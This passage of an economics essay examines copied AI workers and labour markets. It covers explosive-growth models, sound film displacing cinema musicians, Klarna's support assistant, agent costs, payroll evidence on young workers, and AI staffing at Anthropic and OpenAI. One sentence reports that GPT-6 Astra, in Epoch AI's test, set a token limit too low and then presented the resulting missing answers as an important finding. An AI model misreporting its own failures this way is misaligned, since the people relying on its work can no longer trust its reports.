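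AI researchers might find ideas faster than people do, but they would search among the same possibilities. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and write that AI "would not change what is in the pond". Restrepo's model allows AI to do all scientific work, and he still finds no explosive growth. If ideas get harder to find at the rate seen in American data, output grows about 1.32 times as fast as the supply of computation. But Restrepo fixes the growth rate of computation in advance. In Epoch AI's chip economy, faster growth in output produces faster growth in chips, and this feedback makes growth explosive. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the supply of chips can speed up along with everything else, and less about science.

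Rapid progress may also discourage research. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, each innovation displaces the last, so inventors have less time to profit as progress speeds up. If innovations follow one another instantly, nobody has a private reason to invest in the part of research that still requires human work. OpenAI had four months to earn back GPT-5's development cost, which suggests that this concern is realistic for AI itself.

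Explosive growth does not strictly require new ideas. In a separate calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and ask how cheap an AI worker would have to be for investment alone to produce growth of 30% a year. If s is the share of output that a country saves and invests, the cost of building one AI worker has to satisfy

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

If the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, matching it with 2023 hardware would cost about $15,000. At that cost, the formula requires a country to save 20% of its output, a normal rate for a rich country. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the country would have to save everything it produced. Renting an eight-chip server for four years now costs about $13,000 per instance when a hundred instances share it. That is below $15,000, but the formula applies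 only to an AI worker that can do everything an average employee does, including physical work, and the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

### Slow adoption

A very large rise in output can look like ordinary growth if it takes long enough. A 10,000-fold increase spread over 80 years averages about 12% a year. The rise could be this slow if tasks differ so much in difficulty that AI automates office work decades before roof repair. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible delay between the first noticeable effects on the economy and full automation, given how fast chips and software improve.

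*GATE* models this delay task by task. It calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the computation available for the task by the computation needed to match one person. If the largest model has had enough training for the task, each digital worker needs only the minimum computation to run. If it has had too little, extra inference can make up the difference up to a limit, beyond which AI cannot do the task. For example, if a model has had a tenth of the training a task requires and tenfold more inference can make up for it, the same chips supply a tenth as many workers. A larger training run can therefore automate new tasks and increase the number of workers on difficult tasks that AI already does.

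Governments could slow adoption by restricting large training runs or by requiring people in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be so large and training keeps getting cheaper. They cite England's attempts from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and new machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took them abroad anyway, and Parliament gave up. But a rule about how AI is used inside a country may be easier to enforce than a ban on exporting machines, because courts and hospitals cannot easily move abroad to avoid it.

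Erdil and Besiroglu judge each objection "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth by itself. Taking the objections together, they estimate that if AI that can do most or all human work arrives, the chance of explosive growth this century is about even. Their even odds seem more defensible than their confidence about the separate objections, because so much depends on σ and nobody knows much about its value between tasks.

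*GATE* cannot settle the question either, because its results depend on the parameter values its users choose. It holds technology outside AI constant, which probably makes its growth estimates too low, and it leaves out shortages of training data, which could make automation look too quick. It also has no wages or prices. Instead, a single imaginary planner decides how much to invest and when to use each model, to make people as well off as possible over time. Real developers compete and have only months to recover what they spent, so they may release a model earlier than the planner would.

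## Recorded music and the theatre musicians it replaced

Something close to the copying of workers happened to American cinema musicians in the late 1920s. According to Leiter's history of the musicians' union, *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953), about 22,000 musicians played in theatre pits in 1926. Most of those jobs existed because silent films needed accompaniment. That year Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the picture, and in 1927 Fox demonstrated a system that recorded sound on the film. An orchestra could now record a score once in a studio, and any cinema with a copy of the film and the right equipment could play the recording.

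### How fast cinemas changed over

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted 140 sound machines in the country in August 1927. At the start of 1929, 1,300 cinemas had sound, and two years later 13,128 out of 21,993 did. Union contracts that ran for several years delayed some musicians' dismissals, although some cinemas paid to end them early.

| Year | Musicians working in theatres |
|---|---|
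| 1926 | 22,000 |
| 1928–29 | 19,780 |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 |
| 1934 | 4,100 |
| 1950 | 4,085 |

The three middle figures come from a union tax on musicians' earnings, and the others from Leiter.

Leiter attributes the change to cost. An orchestra of 15 at $60 a week each cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost $13,500 to $15,000, or about four months of the orchestra's pay. Most of the cinemas that dismissed their musicians had employed only one to seven. Five players at the same wage cost $15,600 a year, and equipment for a smaller cinema cost $9,000, or about seven months of their pay.

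Leiter calls the saving enormous even after running costs, but one theatre's estimate in *Harvard business reports* (1930) casts some doubt on that. Sound would add about $1,000 a week to its expenses. Interest and depreciation on the equipment came to only $80, while projectionists' wages added $190, and higher film rental, sound newsreels and a synchronisation charge added $600. Dismissing a 15-piece orchestra would have saved $900 a week, so a theatre with these costs would have lost slightly on the change unless its takings rose. At first it could expect larger audiences. According to *The Birth of the Talkies*, a Fox manager said in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30% more business than the year before. Copying a film cost little, but the studios charged cinemas far more than that and so took part of what the cinemas saved on wages.

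The Depression began during the switch to sound, which makes the national figures hard to interpret. To separate the effects of the two, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) did a second study in Washington, D.C., which it believed the slump had affected less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had installed sound. The white cinemas had lost 108 musicians, 60% of the total, and the Black cinemas 21, or 91%. Sound alone could therefore have caused a loss as large as the national one up to 1931. The later fall to 4,100 was probably due more to the Depression. The largest cinemas had kept their orchestras to accompany stage acts, and when money ran short they cut both the acts and the musicians.

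### Who got the new jobs

Sound film also created work for projectionists, but the new projectionists were not former musicians. Cinema chains claimed to have hired more extra projectionists than the roughly 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs. But the projectionists' union, which also represented stagehands, grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931, and in Washington the number of projectionists hardly changed.

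Studios needed about 200 musicians to record film scores, or one for every 50 displaced by 1931. They paid $500 a week, more than eight times the wage in Leiter's example, and hundreds of players travelled to Los Angeles to look for this work. The union eventually let its Los Angeles branch bar newcomers from film jobs. Orchestra jobs were also hard to get, with 20 applicants for every symphony vacancy in 1929. One pianist who had earned about $40 a week in a small cinema was still out of work a year after losing the job, and had taken a civil-service examination as a translator.

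In *Stage to Studio*, Kraft (1996) follows musicians from the first recordings through radio and sound film. He concluded that the effect on working musicians as a group was "devastating" (quoted in H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music*). The employment figures support his conclusion for theatre musicians.

### The union's campaign

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) at first hoped that sound films were a fad, and so did some employers. In another case in *Harvard business reports* (1930), an executive expected audiences to want orchestras back once sound films had become ordinary.

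Some branches of the union wanted members to stop recording for films. Joseph Weber, the AFM's president, refused because he feared that studios would offer guaranteed salaries to players who left the union. The studios could easily have afforded those salaries, since they had only about 200 jobs to fill.

Weber appealed to the public instead. The union bought advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, attacking "canned music" as bad for the art, and collected more than three million coupons from people who joined its Music Defense League. The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years, about as much as theatres had paid their musicians in one week of 1929. Leiter believes it slowed the dismissals, but the employment figures show little sign of that. In the later 1930s the New York branch picketed cinemas and handed out placards for shop windows, but won no lasting gains. According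 to Local 802 AFM's *Music history musicians vs the talkies*, the branch called this a "fight for reemployment" and denied that it was fighting canned music.

### Two strikes and two funds

James Petrillo, who became president of the American Federation of Musicians in 1940, argued that most workers who lose their jobs to a machine did not build it, but musicians were making the recordings that replaced them and could refuse to make more. On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped recording.

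The companies were in no hurry to settle. They had large stocks of unreleased music, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press anyway. Decca gave in after 13 months and was soon recording almost all the new songs. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. By then the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor and signed with Decca, and other artists seemed likely to follow. Petrillo had already turned down a request from President Roosevelt to end the strike.

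Under the settlement, record companies paid the union from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar record. The money went into a fund that hired musicians to give free concerts. The fund collected more than $4.5 million and spent nearly all of it between 1947 and 1950, on almost 19,000 performances and more than 450,000 single engagements.

That works out at about $10 an engagement. The whole fund would have covered about four and a half weeks of 1929 theatre wages, even before allowing for inflation. Much of it also went to people who had never depended on music for a living. Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) says that most recipients were part-timers in small branches, and that many members thought Petrillo was using the money to secure his re-election. The first claim is plausible, since only about 32,400 of the union's 216,000 members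 lived entirely from music in 1947.

Congress reacted to the union's methods with two laws. The Lea Act of 1946 stopped the union from forcing radio stations to hire musicians they did not need, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned welfare funds that a union alone controlled. When the recording contracts expired, the AFM struck again, from 1 January to 14 December 1948. The companies' stockpiled recordings weakened the strike, as did foreign and bootleg records. The strike ended with a new fund under an independent trustee, financed by 1% to 2.5% of the price of each record and open to musicians outside the union. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians*, the fund later supported free concerts in Chicago's Grant Park.

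Petrillo's strikes established that the makers of a copy should pay something to the workers it displaces, which Weber's advertisements had not come close to doing. But the strikes did not bring the jobs back. In 1950 only 458 of the 9,635 cinemas with 500 or more seats employed any musicians. Radio stations could still play records, and in 1949 fewer than a quarter of them employed musicians all year.

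### Why a few performers earn so much

In a 1981 article on "superstars", the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn so much. Suppose that each of 100 towns pays its own singer $10,000 a year, and that audiences value the best singer 5% more than the second best. Recording then lets both sell their singing in every town at almost no extra cost. The second-best singer would cut her price towards zero rather than sell nothing, so the best can charge each town only the difference in value, $500. The best singer earns $50,000 from the 100 towns, five times her old income, and the other 99 earn nothing from recordings.

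Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a more general version. Let p be the share of performers who are at least as good as a given one. Her talent is p^(−b), and the size of the stage she can get is p^(−a). A theatre's revenue is proportional to (size × talent)^(1/d), where d measures how hard it is to serve a large audience. If the best performers get the largest stages,

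pay is proportional to p^(−(a + b)/d)

If b = 0.04, a = 0.46 and d = 1, a performer at the edge of the top 1% is about 10% more talented than one at the edge of the top 10% and earns 3.2 times as much. If a new technology halves d, her talent is unchanged, but she earns ten times as much as the other performer. Koenig's model also predicts that mid-paid jobs become scarcer and some performers leave the profession.

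Economists disagree about how much a performer's success depends on talent. In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Moshe Adler argues that equally talented performers can have very unequal success because people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the artist with others.

### The television experiment

Koenig used early television to test the prediction about pay. Before videotape, most stations had to film their shows live near the antenna, so a new station gave local performers a much larger audience than performers in towns without one had. The federal government used fixed characteristics such as population to decide where stations opened first, so a local boom in entertainment is unlikely to have caused the openings. Koenig compared changes in entertainers' pay and employment between places that gained stations and places that did not. The data cover 722 local labour markets in the censuses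 from 1940 to 1970 and include musicians, actors, dancers and athletes.

| Group of entertainers | Estimated effect of local television |
|---|---|
| Among the top 1% of all US earners | Share doubled, from about 4% to 8% |
| Between the 95th and 99th percentiles | Up by about half, though the true effect could be zero |
| Between the 25th and 90th percentiles | Fewer |
| Lowest-paid quarter | More |
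| All entertainers where a signal was available | Employment down about 13% |

Two historical events make the result on top pay convincing. In 1948 the government stopped issuing licences for four years after discovering an error in how it calculated interference between stations. In the places that narrowly missed getting a station, the share of entertainers with top incomes did not change. Then videotape, invented in 1956, let producers film in one place for the whole country, and by 1970 the local effect had disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, never became a national star and by the 1960s was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

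The employment estimate is less certain, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 25%. Even the top of that range is well below the losses in cinemas, probably because television competed with live shows for audiences, whereas sound film removed the orchestra from a show people already attended. About 60% of the television stars Koenig traced had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, but this could reflect either talent or existing fame, so the study does not settle the argument between Rosen and Adler.

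### Recordings compared with AI models

A cinema owner choosing between a sound system and an orchestra faced much the same calculation as an employer choosing between an AI agent and an employee. The change affected the whole occupation at once because every cinema could buy the same performance. But a recording was much easier to check than an AI's work, because someone could listen to it once and know how it would sound in 13,000 cinemas. An AI instance produces new work every time, so checking one piece gives little evidence about the quality of the next, and employers have to keep paying for review.

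The same flexibility weakens the workers' position. A recording cannot take on a new task, so each new film needed a new score and new sessions, which kept studio musicians in work and gave Petrillo something to withhold. The companies could rely on their stockpiles for a year or two, but they could not release new songs. A model can handle next year's customer complaints without help from the people who answered last year's. A strike by those people might deprive developers of some fresh training data, but the existing models would keep working.

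Performers also had a limited claim on the copies. Band leaders received royalties, but ordinary players got a fee for the session and no share of later sales. The union's funds paid musicians to play live, not for having made the records. Support workers and programmers generally have no contract that entitles them to a share of the revenue from a model that does similar work. A levy like the AFM's would be possible but would not replace many wages. A 2.5% levy on an agent priced at $10 an hour would raise 25 cents an hour, so it would take 120 agent-hours to pay one person $30 for an hour. The levy would be as hard to collect on open-weight models as on the bootleg records of 1948.

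Superstar pay depends on quality being hard to replace with quantity. Koenig told the American Economic Association that the effect disappears "where two mediocre people can achieve just as much as one very good person". Much office work is like that. Once a refund is processed correctly, the customer gains nothing from a better model, so the cheapest model that gets it right should win the business. The best model can earn a premium on difficult research or programming, but the premium goes to the model's owner, and a shortage of chips may prevent the model from serving everyone.

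Live music survived because audiences at concerts and dances were paying for something a recording did not give them. Work that customers want a person to do could survive AI in the same way, and in Hanson's growth model even a small amount of it eventually raises wages. But what customers say they want may be a poor guide to which jobs will survive. When a New York newspaper asked six people about cinema orchestras, five said they would like them back, but the cinemas did not rehire the musicians.

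## Customer support and programming: jobs already shared with copied workers

Customer support and programming are two occupations in which copies of one AI model already do tasks that many people used to do, and evidence on costs and jobs is starting to emerge from both. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer support workers, but later returned to hiring people for support.

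### Klarna's assistant

Klarna launched its assistant, built with OpenAI, in early 2024. That February, Fortune (2024) reported the company's claims that the assistant handled two thirds of customer-service chats, cut the average conversation from 11 minutes to two, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished* quotes the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that deployment cost $2 million to $3 million. If the expected $40 million arrived evenly through the year, it would cover $3 million in about four weeks.

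Critics noticed that Klarna had laid off about 700 employees two years earlier, but the company denied any connection. Klarna's support staff mostly work for four or five large outside firms, which together have more than 650,000 employees. Those firms lost work when the assistant took over chats. Their staff could move to another client's account, at least until that client also bought an assistant. Klarna's own headcount is therefore a poor measure of what happened to support jobs.

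In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for support again. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* reports that Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know "there will always be a human if you want". In August 2025, according to OODA Loop, he rejected many commentators' conclusion that the assistant had failed. He said it was still handling 1.3 million errands a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people, and that Klarna wanted people for higher-end conversations. By November he was putting the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 full-time agents and the savings at $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

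These figures all come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for part of this period. They also depend on how Klarna converts errands into a number of workers. Dividing 1.3 million errands a month among 800 people gives 1,625 each, or about ten an hour, which is believable for someone handling several chats at once. But if the assistant mostly took the easy questions, people would have answered those faster than average, so it replaced fewer workers than Klarna says. Klarna's return to hiring looks more like a division of labour than a retreat from using the assistant, since the assistant's workload did not shrink.

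Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski now expects AI to reduce Klarna's own staff too, from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030. He expects to do this without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. At that rate, Klarna's staff would fall below 2,000 in about two years if it replaced none of those who left, or in about four years if it replaced roughly half.

### An assistant for human agents

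Companies can also give the model to support agents instead of having it talk to customers directly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), using records of 5,179 support agents at a software company. The model suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use or ignore them. Because the company introduced it gradually, the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

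Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. This is probably because the model had learned from past conversations what the best agents tended to say, and passed it on to beginners.

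The tool's gradual introduction makes the productivity result fairly convincing, but the study measured how well agents worked, not how many the company needed. If the number of issues stays fixed, a 14% gain lets the company resolve them in 12% fewer hours. A tool that helps beginners most could also lead a company to hire fewer of them, if those it already employs can handle the work.

### What a programming agent costs

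*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the November 2026 price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than its predecessor. At those prices, the hundred-step task described earlier, in which an agent reads about 10 million tokens and writes 50,000, would cost about $83. Assuming cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, it would cost about $11.50.

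Suppose an agent finishes two such tasks an hour for a programmer's 2,000 working hours a year. The table compares Fable 5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at its August prices.

| Model | One task | One agent for a year | Five agents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, with caching | $0.17 | $700 | $3,300 |
| V4 Pro, no caching | $4.44 | $18,000 | $89,000 |
| Fable 5.2, with caching | $11.50 | $46,000 | $230,000 |
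| Fable 5.2, no caching | $83 | $330,000 | $1.7 million |

One Fable 5.2 agent with caching costs less than a quarter as much as a programmer who costs an employer $200,000 a year. But programmers often run several agents at once, and five agents cost more than the programmer who directs them. Without caching, five agents cost about $140,000 a month.

Some real bills have been that large. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) collects press reports from the spring of 2026. Some heavy users had monthly bills above $150,000, a software engineer in Stockholm said he probably spent more than his salary on Claude, and Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for the year. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at NVIDIA, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". His team researches deep learning, so that cost probably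 includes training models as well as running agents.

These bills rose while the price of a given level of performance was falling about 13-fold a year. If work becomes 13 times cheaper but a team has agents do 20 times as much of it, the team pays about 50% more. Many programmers also switch to each new top model instead of buying last year's performance at a lower price. Some of the extra use is probably waste. Landymore reports that workers competed over who could use the most tokens, and that Meta based performance reviews partly on how much AI employees used.

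Paying more for a faster model can lower the total cost of a task. Anthropic sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If a programmer who costs $100 an hour waits half an hour for a task with an AI bill of $11.50, the total is $61.50. If the faster version speeds up the whole task, the wait falls to 12 minutes and the total to $43, even though the AI bill doubles to $23.

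An AI bill larger than a salary therefore does not show that agents cost more than people for the same work. If the bill equals the programmer's pay, total spending doubles, which is worthwhile if the value of the output more than doubles. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary, which would have to raise the value of their output by about half to break even. None of the reports measured output, so they do not show whether the money was well spent.

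### Work a demanding employer would accept

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

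A score of 65% is a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart where Epoch AI's designer drew a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

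*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on six models, including the two in its title. Again none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Benchmarks tend to use problems that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them, so scores are a poor guide to open-ended work. However, Epoch AI is one small research organisation with high standards, and a firm with more routine work might accept much more of what the models produce.

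The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and web apps. Human evaluators compare an agent's result on a real freelance project with the version a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

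Low acceptance rates can make even a free agent too expensive. Suppose a person can do a job in an hour for $100, the agent costs $11.50, and checking its work takes 20 minutes, or about $33. If p is the chance that the work is acceptable, and the person has to start again when it is not,

expected cost = $11.50 + $33 + (1 − p) × $100

The agent saves money only if p is above about 45%. At 15.8%, the expected cost is $129, and it would still be about $118 if the tokens were free. At 80%, it falls to about $65. A partly useful draft would lower the cost somewhat, since the person would not start from nothing. Programming suits agents well because automatic tests can replace some of the checking.

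An acceptance rate can also rise past the threshold quickly. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of American payroll records from the company ADP. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes.

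In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler comparison. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
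| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, their employment would have grown from 100 to 110. Instead it fell to 89, 19% below that level. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

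Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Base pay hardly changed, so there is no sign yet of cheap agents limiting wages, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly used it to improve their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers.

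Payroll records are more reliable than surveys and numerous enough to follow narrow age groups. But they do not show which employers used AI, so the study can only compare occupations that differ in many other ways. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and allowing for education reduces the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth from 18 points to 9. The pandemic had also raised young people's employment in exposed occupations by 13 points relative to the least exposed, so the first 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since then only reversed that rise.

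Some rival explanations fit the data less well. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is less clear whether the gap holds nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, where the uncertainty range included zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also say that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the calculation.

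### Studies that find little effect

Fewer jobs in exposed occupations need not mean more people out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to look for a rise in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for their first jobs. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the result.

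This design includes people who were never hired, who don't appear in payroll data, but it counts a would-be programmer working in a shop as employed. It also compares 2026 with the previous four years, so if AI had already reduced hiring in some of those years, it would understate the effect.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark two years after the adoption of AI tools, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers could produce the same result by keeping their existing staff but no longer hiring beginners.

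Esposito and Zhang also compared 72 American industries using government records of jobs gained and lost at workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. The more exposed industries did not have clearly larger job losses at existing workplaces or more jobs at new ones. Industry totals include every age group, so they could easily hide a fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25, who make up less than 10% of the ADP sample.

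More recent figures are consistent with weak hiring but give little evidence of its cause. Revelio Labs, which uses online career profiles, put the gap for the youngest workers at 20% in August 2026. In November, Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Extending an old trend cannot separate these causes from the effect of AI.

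Together, the studies provide fairly credible evidence of a hiring gap for young people at large American employers. AI plausibly caused part of the gap, but the results after controlling for education suggest that something else could account for as much as half of it.

### Why losses may come before gains

Esposito and Zhang give a reason to expect statistics to show lost hours of work before new jobs. A software company that already has customers and a queue of support tickets can use AI almost immediately to answer them with fewer hours of human work. Someone who uses AI to start a new company may write the program quickly, but still has to test it and find buyers before hiring anyone.

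In their model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing and human review together cost less than a person, the same comparison that puts a ceiling on wages. They then suppose that AI becomes 50% more efficient and that starting a project takes 25% less effort. The table shows how total paid hours change compared with the same economy without these improvements.

| Assumption | Lowest point | Recovery | After 15 years |
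|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves suddenly and firms can expand at once | −0.07% | Year 4 | +0.27% |
| AI improves suddenly and firms expand slowly | −4.6% | Year 3 | +0.32% |
| AI improves over seven years and firms expand slowly | −0.23% | Year 7 | +0.32% |

In the middle case, wages initially fall by 9% because firms need far fewer hours to make what they already sell and cannot immediately sell more. The third case is closest to the actual pace of adoption, and its loss is too small for employment statistics to detect. Esposito and Zhang accept that their finding of no difference between industries fits both this case and AI having no effect.

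The computing era gives the argument some support. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost nearly a million. Recent studies also find 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help founders most, though many of these businesses are small and may never employ anyone.

The predicted recovery is less certain than the predicted loss. The model includes only one 50% improvement, but in recent years the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by that much about every two months on average. Firms adopt AI much more slowly than that, but repeated improvements could keep causing new losses before the economy recovers from earlier ones. The model also assumes that people will maintain new products, though agents could do some of that work as well. If people choose more leisure as they become richer, paid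 hours can stay below their old level even though consumption rises.

### How copied workers spread

Klarna's assistant went from doing the work of 700 people to doing the work of 853 without separate training for each addition. To add 153 people, a support centre would have had to recruit and train each one, and it would lose some of that training whenever someone left.

Copies can also replace people without layoffs. If a fifth of a department leaves each year and instances take over their work, the department shrinks by almost half in three years. The people who lose most are those who would have filled the vacancies, many of them young. This fits the payroll evidence well, but employers that stopped hiring because of high interest rates would produce the same pattern.

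An improved model is available to all its users at once. When Fable 5.1 learned to make an acceptable chart, every customer could use that skill the same day, whereas a person who learns it adds only one worker who can do it. The supply of chips and the time needed to check the work then limit how fast firms can expand their use of the model. At the ten minutes of review per agent-hour assumed earlier, a firm that wants 600 agents needs 100 reviewers.

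Faults spread in the same way. If an update made Klarna's assistant mishandle 1% of its errands, it would affect 13,000 customers a month, while a support worker with the same fault, handling 1,625 errands a month, would affect about 16.

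## Anthropic and OpenAI: firms staffed partly by their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI can use each new model they develop as staff before anyone else has it, and they pay for the chips it runs on instead of the list price. At OpenAI's reported gross margin for 2025, work that costs a customer $3 costs OpenAI about $2. Any effect of copied workers on how firms operate should therefore appear early at these two companies.

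According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write whole files.

### Measures of AI staffing

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports on Anthropic's October share prospectus. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and explains how Anthropic measures Claude's part in research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the figures for revenue per employee.

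| Figure | Who measured it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | Anthropic | Share of code contributed |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | Tasks weighted by human working time, partly using Claude's own ratings |
| Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March | OpenAI | Estimated success on tasks that researchers gave to agents |
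| Agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October | OpenAI | Running time, in eight-hour days |
| The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October | OpenAI | Tokens at list prices |
| Revenue per employee of about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI in May | Epoch AI | Revenue divided by staff |

The first two rows differ so much because writing code is only part of a task. To "lead" a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. If an engineer plans a change and has Claude write it, the code counts toward the 90% but the task doesn't count toward the 26%. Claude's ratings of its own work could also bias the 26% figure.

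The success rate of agents at OpenAI doubled in seven months, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. But researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, and better choices may explain part of the gain. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, left out uncertain cases, and found that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

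At $2,400 a day, a researcher uses about $600,000 of AI in a year of 250 working days. The median daily bill was just over $600 in mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in two months. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 eight-hour days of agent running time gives about $53 per agent-hour. The true average cost per hour is probably higher, because the running time is an average raised by heavy users, while the bill is a median. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day.

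OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this answer implies that six people with agents would be worth ten without them, or 1.67 times as much each. Answers to hypothetical questions like this are weak evidence. METR (2026), which tests AI models and assesses their risks, criticised a similar staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

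Both companies earned more revenue per employee than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Their employees are not necessarily more productive by the same margin, because a firm that replaces salaries with computing raises its revenue per employee even if its profit stays the same. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which left less than $6 million of its $14 million in revenue per employee.

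### More code than research

Infobae reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research did not speed up nearly as much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made the same point about an earlier figure, an eightfold increase, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

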